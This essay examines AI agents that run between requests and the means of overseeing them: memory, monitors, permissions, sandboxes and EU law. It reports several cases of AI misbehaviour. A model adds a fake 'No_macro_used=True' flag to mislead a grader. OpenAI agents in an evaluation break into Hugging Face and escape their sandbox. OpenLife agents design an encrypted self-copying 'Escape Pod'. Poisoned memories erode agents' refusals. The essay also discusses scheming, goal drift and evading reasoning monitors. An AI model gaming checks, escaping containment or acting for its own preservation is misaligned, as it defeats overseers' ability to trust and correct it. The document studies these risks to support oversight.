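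Context can still change what a model does. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 received a line of code that rewarded even numbers, followed by a request for a random odd number. It answered 42 and did not mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The result was fragile and didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface, but it suggests that an unwritten representation of the reward was affecting the answer.

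In a more troubling case, Claude Mythos Preview was told during training not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions of its activations read like a plan to mislead a grader, and none of this appeared in its written output. This is closer to a second line of thought, but it still concerned how to get through the assigned task, and the only account of the plan came from a verbalizer known to invent details.

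In a second line of thought, each step would lead to the next. The Russian guess and the word "aquariums" persisted, but nobody has shown that the model worked anything out from them. Researchers could test for this by putting a puzzle in the context window and having the model copy a long, unrelated text, without ever asking for the solution. If the intermediate results appeared in the activations in order, followed by the answer, a leftover association would not explain this well. If each step did depend on the one before, blocking an early step should prevent the later ones.

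A linear probe would suit this test better than a verbalizer, which might solve the puzzle itself. The researchers would also need to run the probe on scrambled versions of the puzzle to check that it wasn't just responding to the numbers in the text.

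## Could thinking without a task make an agent less safe?

Agents with free time write notes and take actions that nobody asked for, whether or not they also have a hidden second line of thought. There are four main arguments that this activity could make them less safe, but only the one about memory has good experimental support.

### No instruction to deviate from

One argument is about detecting misbehaviour:

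1. People often recognise misbehaviour by comparing what an agent did with what someone asked for.
2. An agent without a task has no request to compare its actions with.
3. Therefore, nobody can tell when such an agent has deviated.

This argument rests on reasoning alone. Its premises are sound, but its conclusion goes too far, because people can forbid an agent from doing things without assigning it a task. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It chooses its own jobs, using built-in routines for checking the system and improving itself. A preset policy lets it inspect, report, build tools and do reversible maintenance, but forbids it from publishing anything, making payments or changing the system destructively. If the agent paid a bill, anyone who knew the policy could call that a deviation.

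Limits like these cover only what their author thought of. The email assistant with the supplier project asked two suppliers for price lists, and it isn't clear whether GenericAgent's policy would treat such an email as publishing. If the employee had assigned a task, a reviewer could at least check whether the email helped with it. Without one, the reviewer has to know enough about the company to judge whether the email was a good idea.

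Limits may also affect how an agent behaves in the first place. OpenClaw's default instructions describe the agent as an assistant with no independent goals and add, "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) deleted this passage to study agents that try to keep themselves running. The agents then sent many more messages on their own initiative. The researchers had also made other changes, including telling the agents they were artificial life, so the deletion may explain only part of the increase.

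### Mistakes that settle into memory

The argument about memory has more steps:

1. An agent that runs between requests reads things and writes notes that its user may never see.
2. Some of those notes will be wrong, through the agent's own mistakes or because somebody planted false information.
3. Later sessions rely on the notes.
4. Therefore, a mistake from a time when nobody wanted anything can affect many tasks that people do assign.

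How much later sessions rely on the notes depends on the harness. In the design that *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes, the harness adds the agent's memory file to its instructions at the start of every session, so anything in the file acts as a standing instruction. The agent also writes its own list of background jobs, and by default a timer wakes it every 30 minutes to do them. According to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), errors can build up in a memory that the agent keeps rewriting, whereas an error in a fixed collection of documents affects one lookup at a time.

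*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole chain with five OpenClaw agents. The agents had different personalities but all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. During a background run, each agent read a false post on a private copy of a social network for agents. Some posts recommended software with a known security flaw. Others promoted a fictional financial product with a hidden weakness or cited a research paper that didn't exist. Each post appeared to come from a moderator, and every comment agreed with it.

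The agent then did unrelated work, and in most conditions the user asked it to save things to memory but didn't mention the post. In a new session, the user asked for advice on the same subject. The researchers counted an agent as misled if it recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or treated the invented paper as real. They repeated the experiment with a feed in which only one of 20 posts was false.

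| How the user asked the agent to save | Single post: saved (%) | Single post: misled later (%) | Feed: saved (%) | Feed: misled later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual hint | 27 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Polite request | 40 | 24 | 18 | 11 |
| Direct instruction | 64 | 42 | 13 | 7 |
| Request to review the whole session | 91 | 76 | 29 | 18 |

These agents could not search the web in the new session. When agents could search, the highest rate of misled answers fell from 76 to 42 percent for the single post and from 18 to 11 percent for the feed. With nine false posts and five agents, each percentage seems to cover 45 runs, so 18 percent would be only eight runs.

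No agent saved the false claim unless the user asked it to save something. A system that chooses what to keep on its own schedule, as Anthropic's dreaming does, might save such a claim without being asked, but the experiment didn't include one. The experiment also used a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, whose developers have since changed how it stores uneventful background runs.

A memory can also do harm when everything in it is true. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, give the example of an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes on one diabetic patient and later includes them in a reply to another. To measure such failures, they filled agents' memories with more and more routine office work. At each stage they gave the agents the same test requests, without letting them save anything new. A failure counted only under this condition:

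memory failure = unsafe answer with memory + safe answer without memory + unsafe content that came from the memory

Failures generally became more common as the memory grew. In two simulated offices, the failure rate on test requests reached roughly 30 to 50 percent for memory systems that searched widely through old records, but mostly stayed between 10 and 20 percent for a system that favoured recent ones. These rates overstate the everyday risk because the stress test used requests that had already caused a failure in a pilot. With randomly chosen requests, failure rates were lower but still rose as memory grew.

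Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a developer's computer. Each agent had an old note describing a workflow that could expose passwords or other credentials. The agents were more likely to follow the workflow and reveal them when their notes also included up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated material. This happened in all seven combinations of model and software, and no agent pointed out the problem.

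*Your Agent May Misevolve* reports a larger effect. A coding agent refused 99.4 percent of harmful requests before it had any memory. After it had collected strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems, it refused 54.4 percent, although its weights had not changed. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also reports that models became substantially less safe when they received misleading memories, and that warnings in the prompt were not enough to prevent this.

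Experiments therefore provide good support for the claim that memory can make later work less safe. The evidence that idle time makes this worse is weaker, because the coding agent's memories came from assigned work and Al-Tawaha and colleagues used simulated work. The agents in the island study did write down false beliefs during their free time, with no attacker involved. The extra risk probably arises because users usually read the answers to their questions but may never look at notes from a background run.

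### Second thoughts about goals

An agent with time to reflect might also reconsider what it is trying to do. Seth Herd makes this case in the essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025). It can be summarised like this:

1. Developers train agents to divide a job into smaller goals and to check each one against the larger goal it serves.
2. An agent could apply the same check to the user's request and ask why it is following it.
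3. The answer is unclear, because an agent's goals are implicit in its weights and several different goals could explain the same good behaviour.
4. An agent with a memory store can keep whatever it concludes.
5. Therefore, it may settle on an interpretation of its goals that its developers never intended.

For example, a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless might decide that harmlessness matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. Herd assumes the model is well-behaved to begin with. The danger comes from reasoning about unfamiliar situations, such as how its values would apply if it ran the world. Its training may never have covered these, so nobody knows what it would conclude.

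In Herd's scenario, the reasoning starts during a task or just after one. The agent finishes comparing product reviews, asks why it was doing that, and keeps asking. This doesn't require idle time, but idle time would provide more opportunities for it.

One objection is that questioning a goal rarely helps an agent achieve it. For example, an agent that is supposed to fetch coffee won't fetch it if it decides to do something else. Herd replies that an agent can also fail by misunderstanding its goal, so it has a reason to clarify the goal.

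Training on long tasks should also discourage agents from changing goals, because an agent that abandons its task loses the reward. Herd expects this pressure to be only just strong enough to stop the behaviour during training, and perhaps too weak in new situations. Free time may be one of those situations, because the agent has no task to abandon.

The model might also reach a harmless conclusion, for instance that its only goal is to follow instructions. Herd thinks this is possible but wouldn't rely on it.

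This argument rests almost entirely on reasoning. Herd had found no direct experiments by September 2025, and tried the argument in a single long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1. With a lot of prompting, the model could follow the arguments and produce many of them itself. It also showed some interest in preventing later changes to its own goals, which would be reassuring only if those goals were good.

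A model could also acquire bad goals without any reflection. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) argues that future models trained like today's could learn to deceive people for higher rewards, and could learn goals that carry over to situations outside their training. Researchers often call it *scheming* when a model hides such goals from the people who supervise it. If this reasoning about future systems is right, the goals would exist before the agent had any free time, and free time would mainly give it a chance to plan.

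### From leftover information to unrequested action

An agent may not need a new goal to do something nobody requested. The argument for this starts from how language models work:

1. A language model continues the text in its context window.
2. What it found during a job, such as a fault in a file or a colleague's address, stays in that window after the job is done.
3. An agent with many tools has many ways to act on this information, and stopping is only one of its options.
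4. Therefore, an agent that keeps running will sometimes act on the information even though nobody asked it to.

In 1983, the neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who picked up and used whatever objects were in front of them. Such a patient may put on a second pair of glasses without any plan to wear two. Similarly, an agent may send an unnecessary email without having a hidden aim.

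The weak point is the step about options, because having many possible actions doesn't make any of them likely. A model could have a thousand ways to continue working and still stop 99 percent of the time. Developers train models to stop when a job is done, and some agents on the island replied with only a full stop when repeatedly prompted to continue.

Even so, a small chance can add up when the harness keeps calling the model. Suppose an agent takes an unrequested action in 1 percent of its background runs, and each run is independent. If a timer wakes it every 30 minutes, it has 48 runs a day:

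chance of at least one unrequested action in a day = 1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 38 percent

Agents have been observed acting unasked. Audel, the agent in Laude Institute's office chat, audited a colleague's code and edited a restriction on itself. In the OpenLife project, an agent called liv received an unsolicited email containing an access key for an online service. It ran a command with the key before checking whether the sender was legitimate. Another agent, sami, built a small game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for one.

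Both OpenLife cases fit the idea that agents act on whatever is in front of them, but they also fit the simpler explanation that models learn in training to help anyone who writes to them. To separate the two, researchers could give agents the same job and rules, vary the number of tools and the amount of leftover information, and count the actions unrelated to the job. Until someone does this, only reasoning supports the proposed mechanism, although observations give some support to its conclusion.

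### How harmless have idle agents been?

Idle agents have done little damage, which is the most direct reply to all of these arguments. None of the agents in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* asked for more capabilities. The six OpenLife agents ran for about twelve weeks with internet access, and Masumori and colleagues saw no harmful escalation, seizing of resources or attempts to escape containment. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and sami sold a book of essays for $5.

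This is encouraging, but there have been few such runs. If 18 independent runs contain no serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 15 percent per run, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Szeider's agents also could not act on the outside world. In OpenLife, people controlled the agents' budgets and could stop any of them. Masumori and colleagues say their results are "no safety guarantee".

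Some of the OpenLife agents' projects would be worrying in a less controlled setting. For example, they devised an "Escape Pod" protocol, which allows an encrypted copy of an agent to move elsewhere only after the group agrees that the agent's host computer has died. OpenLife treated running out of money as death and had removed the rule against self-preservation, so this is weak evidence about ordinary office assistants. It does suggest that instructions can strongly affect what idle agents find worth doing.

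Limited ability may also have kept the agents harmless. Masumori and colleagues found that models good at solving assigned problems were much worse at finding and solving problems that would help them survive. No agent earned enough to pay for itself, and the researchers eventually gave each an allowance of $15 a day. More capable models might be better at choosing projects that are useful to them, including harmful ones.

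Another reply is that people can read what these agents are thinking. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that agents with goals stored in ordinary language are more predictable, which makes a catastrophic loss of control less likely. Readable notes do help. For example, Cloos and colleagues traced skills on the island to entries in the agents' files.

But readable text protects people only if someone reads it and it contains what matters. OpenClaw hides background runs from the chat window by default, and the false claims in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were in plain text files that a user could have opened. The experiments on test awareness also suggest that models can represent things internally without writing them down.

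### Is a task more dangerous than free time?

Pressure to complete a task may be more dangerous than having no task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform. The agents all had a task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which the evaluation organisation METR published that August. Those that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

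The incident is strong evidence that giving an agent a task doesn't make it safe. Nothing comparable happened in the experiments with free time, but that is weaker evidence that free time is safer, because the two groups of agents were so different. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking problems, while these studies had a few dozen idle agents, which mostly had notebooks or simulated blocks to work with.

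Pressure to succeed also doesn't explain everything the OpenAI agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task. A clear instruction made the deviation easy to identify, consistent with the argument about detection, but didn't prevent it.

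Nobody had assigned the break-in, so in that respect it resembles the unrequested projects of idle agents. An agent with an impossible task, like an idle one, has to find something to do that its instructions don't specify, but it also has a strong reason to keep trying. This combination of freedom and pressure may be more dangerous than either alone. If so, an agent whose job goes wrong overnight deserves more concern than one that finishes early.

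### The case for safe playgrounds

Cloos and colleagues, the MIT researchers behind the island study, also warn that an agent's self-direction can conflict with following instructions and could weaken the oversight that keeps it under control. They write that an agent, like a child, should be able to play when the setting is suitable and follow instructions strictly when it isn't. Training agents only to play could upset this balance.

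The researchers recommend developing play alongside existing safety methods, with extra monitoring and containment while agents have so much freedom. A self-driving car on the road or a robot in a factory should not improvise. Agents should instead explore in "playgrounds", sealed-off simulated worlds that record everything that happens.

The warning is a judgement, since the study did not test whether play made agents less obedient. The island agents worked on the goals the researchers later gave them, but each test began in a new session, so no agent had to abandon a project of its own. In a harder test, researchers would interrupt an agent halfway through a project it had chosen and tell it to finish a dull job before returning to the project.

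## How can people oversee thinking that no task prompted?

A sealed sandbox works for research, but an agent that helps with someone's work needs access to that person's mail, files and calendar. In the autumn of 2026, commercial agents with this access began looking for things to do between requests.

### What always-on products do when nobody asks

OpenAI launched *dots* on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a dot is an always-on agent with its own cloud computer. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own.

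When nobody is working with a dot, it reads the connected apps and looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats the company's example of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests a dot could notice that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and request a refund once the user agrees.

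Nobody told the dot to look for a missing invoice, so this is more open-ended than the email assistant's nightly tidying. Its similarity to the assistant's supplier project depends on what the user lets the dot do without approval.

Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that background research by OpenAI's agents, called dots, uses read-only tools, and that users can set Custom Rules to block an action or require approval for it. An Activity View lets users watch ongoing work and redirect it. Users must always do some sensitive jobs themselves, such as changing a password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts.

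At first, only subscribers to some of the more expensive plans could use dots, and companies on the Enterprise plan had to switch them on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would show how people used it. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan and enabled them by default for Enterprise customers. A company that doesn't want its employees' agents reading their apps in the background now has to opt out.

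Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also keep working while its user's computer is asleep. Codex Cloud runs each task in an isolated workspace. A related service scans code for security problems on a schedule and prepares fixes for someone to review. People have specified the work in both cases, so neither is undirected in the way a dot's research can be.

Reynar, whose company sells a competing product, points out that each dot works for one person. If a software vendor emails an office manager that a contract will renew a month early, the manager's dot may flag the email, but the colleague who planned to cancel some licences before the renewal may never hear about it. This matters for oversight because the person who approves an agent's action may not be the person it affects. The suppliers who received the email assistant's messages had no say in whether it sent them.

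Anthropic's guide to building always-on agents divides the software around the model into an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The inbox is a stored list of everything that should wake the agent. If each source called the agent directly, two events could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The list could also help a reviewer find out what started a run. It would help less with a continuous harness, where most calls follow from the agent's own output.

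The guide attributes the recent interest in such agents partly to falling costs. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78 percent less per solved task than Opus 5, so the same budget would pay for about four and a half times as many solved tasks. As idle processing becomes cheaper, cost will be less of a limit on how much of it people have to oversee.

### How much would someone have to read?

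Suppose an agent writes one 500-token thought every 30 seconds, day and night. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and a person reads 250 words a minute.

thoughts per day = 86,400 seconds ÷ 30 = 2,880

tokens per day = 2,880 × 500 = 1.44 million

reading time = 1.44 million × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 4,320 minutes = 72 hours

Keeping up with one agent would take nine people, each reading for eight hours a day. A company would have to use a *monitor*, a second model that reads the thoughts and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless thoughts, it raises about 29 false alarms per agent per day. Checking them takes nearly two and a half hours, at five minutes each.

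Reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms. Suppose one thought in 10,000 is a real problem and the monitor catches 80 percent of such problems. It would catch about one problem every four days and raise about 125 false alarms in the same period. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one too, even if it is real.

One way to reduce the load is to check only the thoughts that lead the agent to use a tool or save a note. If these are 2 percent of the total, the numbers look like this:

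| | Every thought | Only thoughts that lead to an action or a saved note |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts per day | 2,880 | 58 |
| Tokens per day | 1.44 million | 28,800 |
| Human reading time | 72 hours | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| False alarms per day | 29 | about 0.6 |

One person could read the second column. But in a continuous harness, each thought enters the context for later ones, so an agent could develop a plan over hundreds of thoughts before acting. The harness should therefore keep the full log so the reviewer can trace how the agent arrived at an action that looks odd.

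False alarms also tend to come in groups. If an agent spends an hour writing a story about a burglary, the monitor may flag all 120 thoughts for the same reason. A system that grouped related alarms would show the reviewer one case.

### Can people rely on reasoning traces?

All of this assumes that the text reveals what the agent is doing. The best-known case for that is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, a group that included researchers from competing AI companies. "Chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace. Their main argument runs as follows:

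1. A single forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence.
2. To reason for longer than that, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.
3. On a hard enough task, some of the reasoning must therefore appear in the text.
4. If people can understand that text, a monitor can sometimes spot a harmful plan before the model carries it out.

They add that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. This tendency is a weaker basis for monitoring because training could change it.

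Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning traces. Future models might reason in vectors instead of words. Developers might also reward models for traces that look good, which could teach the models to leave out evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI says it tries not to grade traces during training but has found cases where it did so by accident. Developers of idle agents could make the same mistake by penalising strange free-time thoughts. An agent might then stop writing such thoughts without changing what it does.

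Later evidence on monitoring is fairly favourable for agents that have a task. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors that saw reasoning traces did better than those that saw only actions and answers. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind made harmful tasks difficult enough that models had to reason in writing. The models could learn to hide what they were doing but needed considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

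OpenAI has also monitored its own coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, its monitoring system covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. The system flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as some they hadn't.

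If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, no more than one session in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. The 1 percent false alarm rate in the example may be too high, although a whole coding session isn't comparable to a single thought. We also can't tell from a low alert rate how much the monitor missed. Comparing its alerts with employees' reports tests it only on problems that a person had noticed. And the monitor worked after the fact, too late to stop an agent from sending an email.

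### Does monitoring weaken without a hard task?

The argument that a model needs to write out its reasoning is probably weaker for simple actions. It depends on a problem too hard to solve in one pass, and an idle agent may not have one. Forwarding a document or running a command takes little reasoning. The OpenLife agent that received a stranger's access key could have decided to try the key without writing down why. For actions like these, a reviewer depends mostly on the model's habit of explaining itself. Idle thoughts may also be short, and Guan and colleagues found short traces harder to monitor.

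Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can do more without writing out their reasoning. Most of the test awareness that Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview appeared only in the model's activations.

An agent that plans a project on Monday and continues it on Thursday needs a written record of the plan, even when each step is easy. A monitor should therefore be better at catching a week-long project than a rash action that takes one call.

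But the record could be vague. A reviewer would learn very little from "Continue with the supplier idea" without Monday's notes. A monitor that scores each thought separately probably wouldn't flag it, so monitors need to evaluate related thoughts together.

The monitoring tests above all gave models tasks. To measure how much less protection monitoring provides without a task, researchers could plant the same temptation, such as a file of passwords, in an assigned job and in an idle run. They could then compare how often the trace shows warning signs before the agent uses the file.

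### Looking inside the model

Probes and verbalizers can sometimes detect what a model has not written down, so they are most useful for the easy, unexplained actions that reasoning traces may miss. A probe also uses little enough compute to run on every token.

Choosing what a probe should look for is hard when nobody knows what an idle agent will think about. A verbalizer avoids that problem, but it can be wrong and would give people more to read. If it wrote 500 tokens about every token in the example, it would produce 720 million tokens a day, so people could read only a sample.

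Both methods require access to the model's activations. For a hosted model, usually only the developer has that access, so a company that buys an agent has to rely on the seller to use these methods.

### Reviewing memory before the agent uses it

If a monitor misses a bad thought, someone who reviews what the agent saves can still catch the thought's effects. With Anthropic's dreaming, a developer can compare the new memory store with the old one before any agent uses the new one.

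Review works best on mistakes that the reviewer can recognise. An employee who knows that a supplier was late only twice can correct a note that calls it unreliable, but might accept a note that cites an invented research paper. Reviewers could also approve a set of true notes that becomes dangerous only when combined with a later request, like the medical assistant's notes about one patient. Reviewing dreams also doesn't cover notes that agents save directly while they work.

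Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, offer a more systematic way to judge what an agent keeps. They call an agent always-on if information from past sessions affects what it does later, even if it rarely runs. Besides notes, this information includes permissions, passwords, unfinished jobs and the conditions that wake the agent. They ask six questions about each item, which can be applied to the note about the supplier:

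- *Authority:* Does the note permit the agent to do anything, such as look for a replacement?
- *Scope:* Can it affect only this employee's work, or everyone's?
- *Mutability:* Can later evidence revise it?
- *Provenance:* Which emails did it come from, and when?
- *Recoverability:* If it is wrong, can someone undo what the agent did because of it?
- *Actionability:* Is it evidence, a preference or an instruction?

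Provenance would have helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because a label showing that a note came from a social network post would have given the user a reason to doubt it. Recoverability is harder to provide. The employee can delete the note about the supplier, but that doesn't remove the spreadsheet based on it or unsend the emails.

The survey by Ding and colleagues, which Bronsdon cited, covers 435 works and found more research on accumulating information than on governing it. It calls *rollback*, the ability to return to an earlier state, "the rarest capability". Ding and colleagues selected the works to map a particular field and didn't try to count everything published, so the finding describes where researchers have put their effort and doesn't measure how many commercial agents lack these controls.

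### Limiting what an agent can do

Restricting an agent's permissions works even when nobody understands the agent's reasons. An agent that cannot send email cannot email a supplier, whether it wanted to because of a false memory, a planted instruction or a good idea.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) explains that agents like OpenClaw are insecure by default because they combine untrusted inputs, autonomous action, extensibility and privileged access to a computer in one loop. Limiting such an agent to read-only access during background research removes much of the danger from autonomous action, but the agent still reads untrusted material. If it can also save what it reads, a false claim could affect a later session in which it has permission to act.

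OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a setting called "Always ask", which requires approval even before ChatGPT reads an app's information, and another that lets it read without asking. "Always ask" doesn't suit an agent that searches in the background, because the user would have to approve one search after another. The other setting avoids these interruptions but lets the agent read everything in the app.

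Requiring approval before an action has a similar weakness. The tester whose dot prepared an invoice could easily check the amount and the recipient, but someone with 30 such requests a day may stop checking. Approval is more useful when it is limited to a few actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

Spending limits cap some losses. The OpenLife agents could spend no more than their allowance, and purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval, according to Ortiz. But an agent may be able to leak a patient's records while spending almost nothing. A limit on tokens would also reduce how much a person has to read. If the agent in the example were limited to 100 thoughts a night, it would write 50,000 tokens, which a person could read in two and a half hours.

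### Keeping the agent in a sandbox

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment where software runs without reaching the rest of a computer or network. It protects other systems from the agent's mistakes, and if something goes wrong, people can often delete the sandbox and start again. A dot's own cloud computer offers some of this protection.

Much of a dot's usefulness comes from its ability to connect to more than 4,000 apps outside its computer. A sandbox doesn't stop the agent from sending a harmful message through an email account it has permission to use. Agents can also escape a sandbox, as OpenAI's did during a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to isolate them.

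OpenAI combines sandboxing, automatic review, separate identities for agents, and records of what they do for the persistent agents it uses within the company. When an agent has a separate identity, people can tell from the log whether an employee or the agent sent a message. If the agent uses the employee's account, recipients may not be able to tell which of them sent it.

### What is normal for this agent?

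When an agent acts without a request, a reviewer can compare its behaviour with what it usually does when idle. Before giving an agent access to real accounts, a company could run it in a sandbox for a few weeks and record how often it writes notes, opens files and sends messages while idle. Once the agent has access, the company could look for changes from that record.

Suppose an agent sends two unrequested messages in an average week, at random times. It would send five or more in about 5 percent of weeks by chance. It would send ten or more in fewer than one week in 20,000, so someone should investigate if that happens.

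Comparing an agent's activity with what is normal for it could catch a sudden change caused by a planted note, a faulty update or a new tool, even if nobody had thought of a rule against the behaviour. It would miss a bad habit the agent had from the start. It could also miss slow drift if the company kept updating what it counted as normal.

Like the free-time tests, a baseline applies only to one model with the harness and prompt it will use. A company that switched models without updating its baseline could get many false alarms, or miss behaviour that was unusual for the new model.

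### What does European law require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems "during the period in which they are in use". This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its *intended purpose* or misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

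Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, might not cover some undirected activity. The Act treats systems intended for evaluating job candidates as high-risk. Suppose an ordinary email assistant finds job applications in a mailbox and ranks the candidates without being asked. Nobody intended the assistant for recruitment, so Article 14 might not apply to it.

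The rule on misuse doesn't clearly fill the gap. It covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, and an agent's own initiative isn't clearly either of these. A regulator could argue that by advertising an agent that finds ways to help, a provider intends a very wide range of uses, possibly including this one. Providers might respond by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions, but this would help only if the agent followed the exclusion when idle.

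Many of the oversight measures that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems would also work when a system has no task. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The measures have to match the system's risks and level of autonomy, so an agent that acts on its own initiative should need closer oversight.

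The requirements don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, oversight of what an agent does when it has no task depends largely on other laws and on what companies choose to provide.

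### Forbid it, schedule it or watch it?

The simplest policy is to forbid idle thought by having the harness call the model only when someone makes a request or a specified job is due. Ordinary software can enforce this without anyone interpreting the model's thoughts. Current evidence suggests we would lose little, since most of the measured benefits of processing between requests came from work that people had planned. But the ban would not stop unrequested thoughts or actions during assigned tasks, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face all had tasks. It would also rule out discoveries like the agent Audel's overnight finding that its memory process wasn't working.

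A company can schedule idle processing for set purposes. This kind of processing, which includes sleep-time compute and dreaming, has the best evidence of benefit, and its purpose gives a reviewer something to compare the result with. The purpose has to be specific enough to check. A reviewer could identify a deviation from "Summarise this week's supplier emails, cite the email behind each claim and change nothing else", but not from "Look for ways to help", even if it ran at the same time every night. The drawback of a specific purpose is that the agent may overlook something important that its instructions don't mention.

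Letting agents think freely under supervision can be useful because they may discover things nobody thought to ask for, as the island agents did when they learned to throw while jumping. It can also expose a model's habits before they cause problems. For example, a developer could learn in a sandbox that a model tends to contact strangers, before giving it access to a customer's email. The drawbacks are that people have a lot of text to review and can't be sure how much it reveals.

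An agent doesn't need the same policy everywhere. A company could let a copy of its email assistant explore freely in a sandbox with invented messages, and limit the working version to scheduled jobs. If the company wanted the working version to look for problems more broadly, it could allow read-only research and require approval for anything that leaves the company. The assistant could still notice the late deliveries and build its spreadsheet overnight. In the morning, the employee would find a suggestion to ask two other suppliers for prices, and could decide whether to send the emails.
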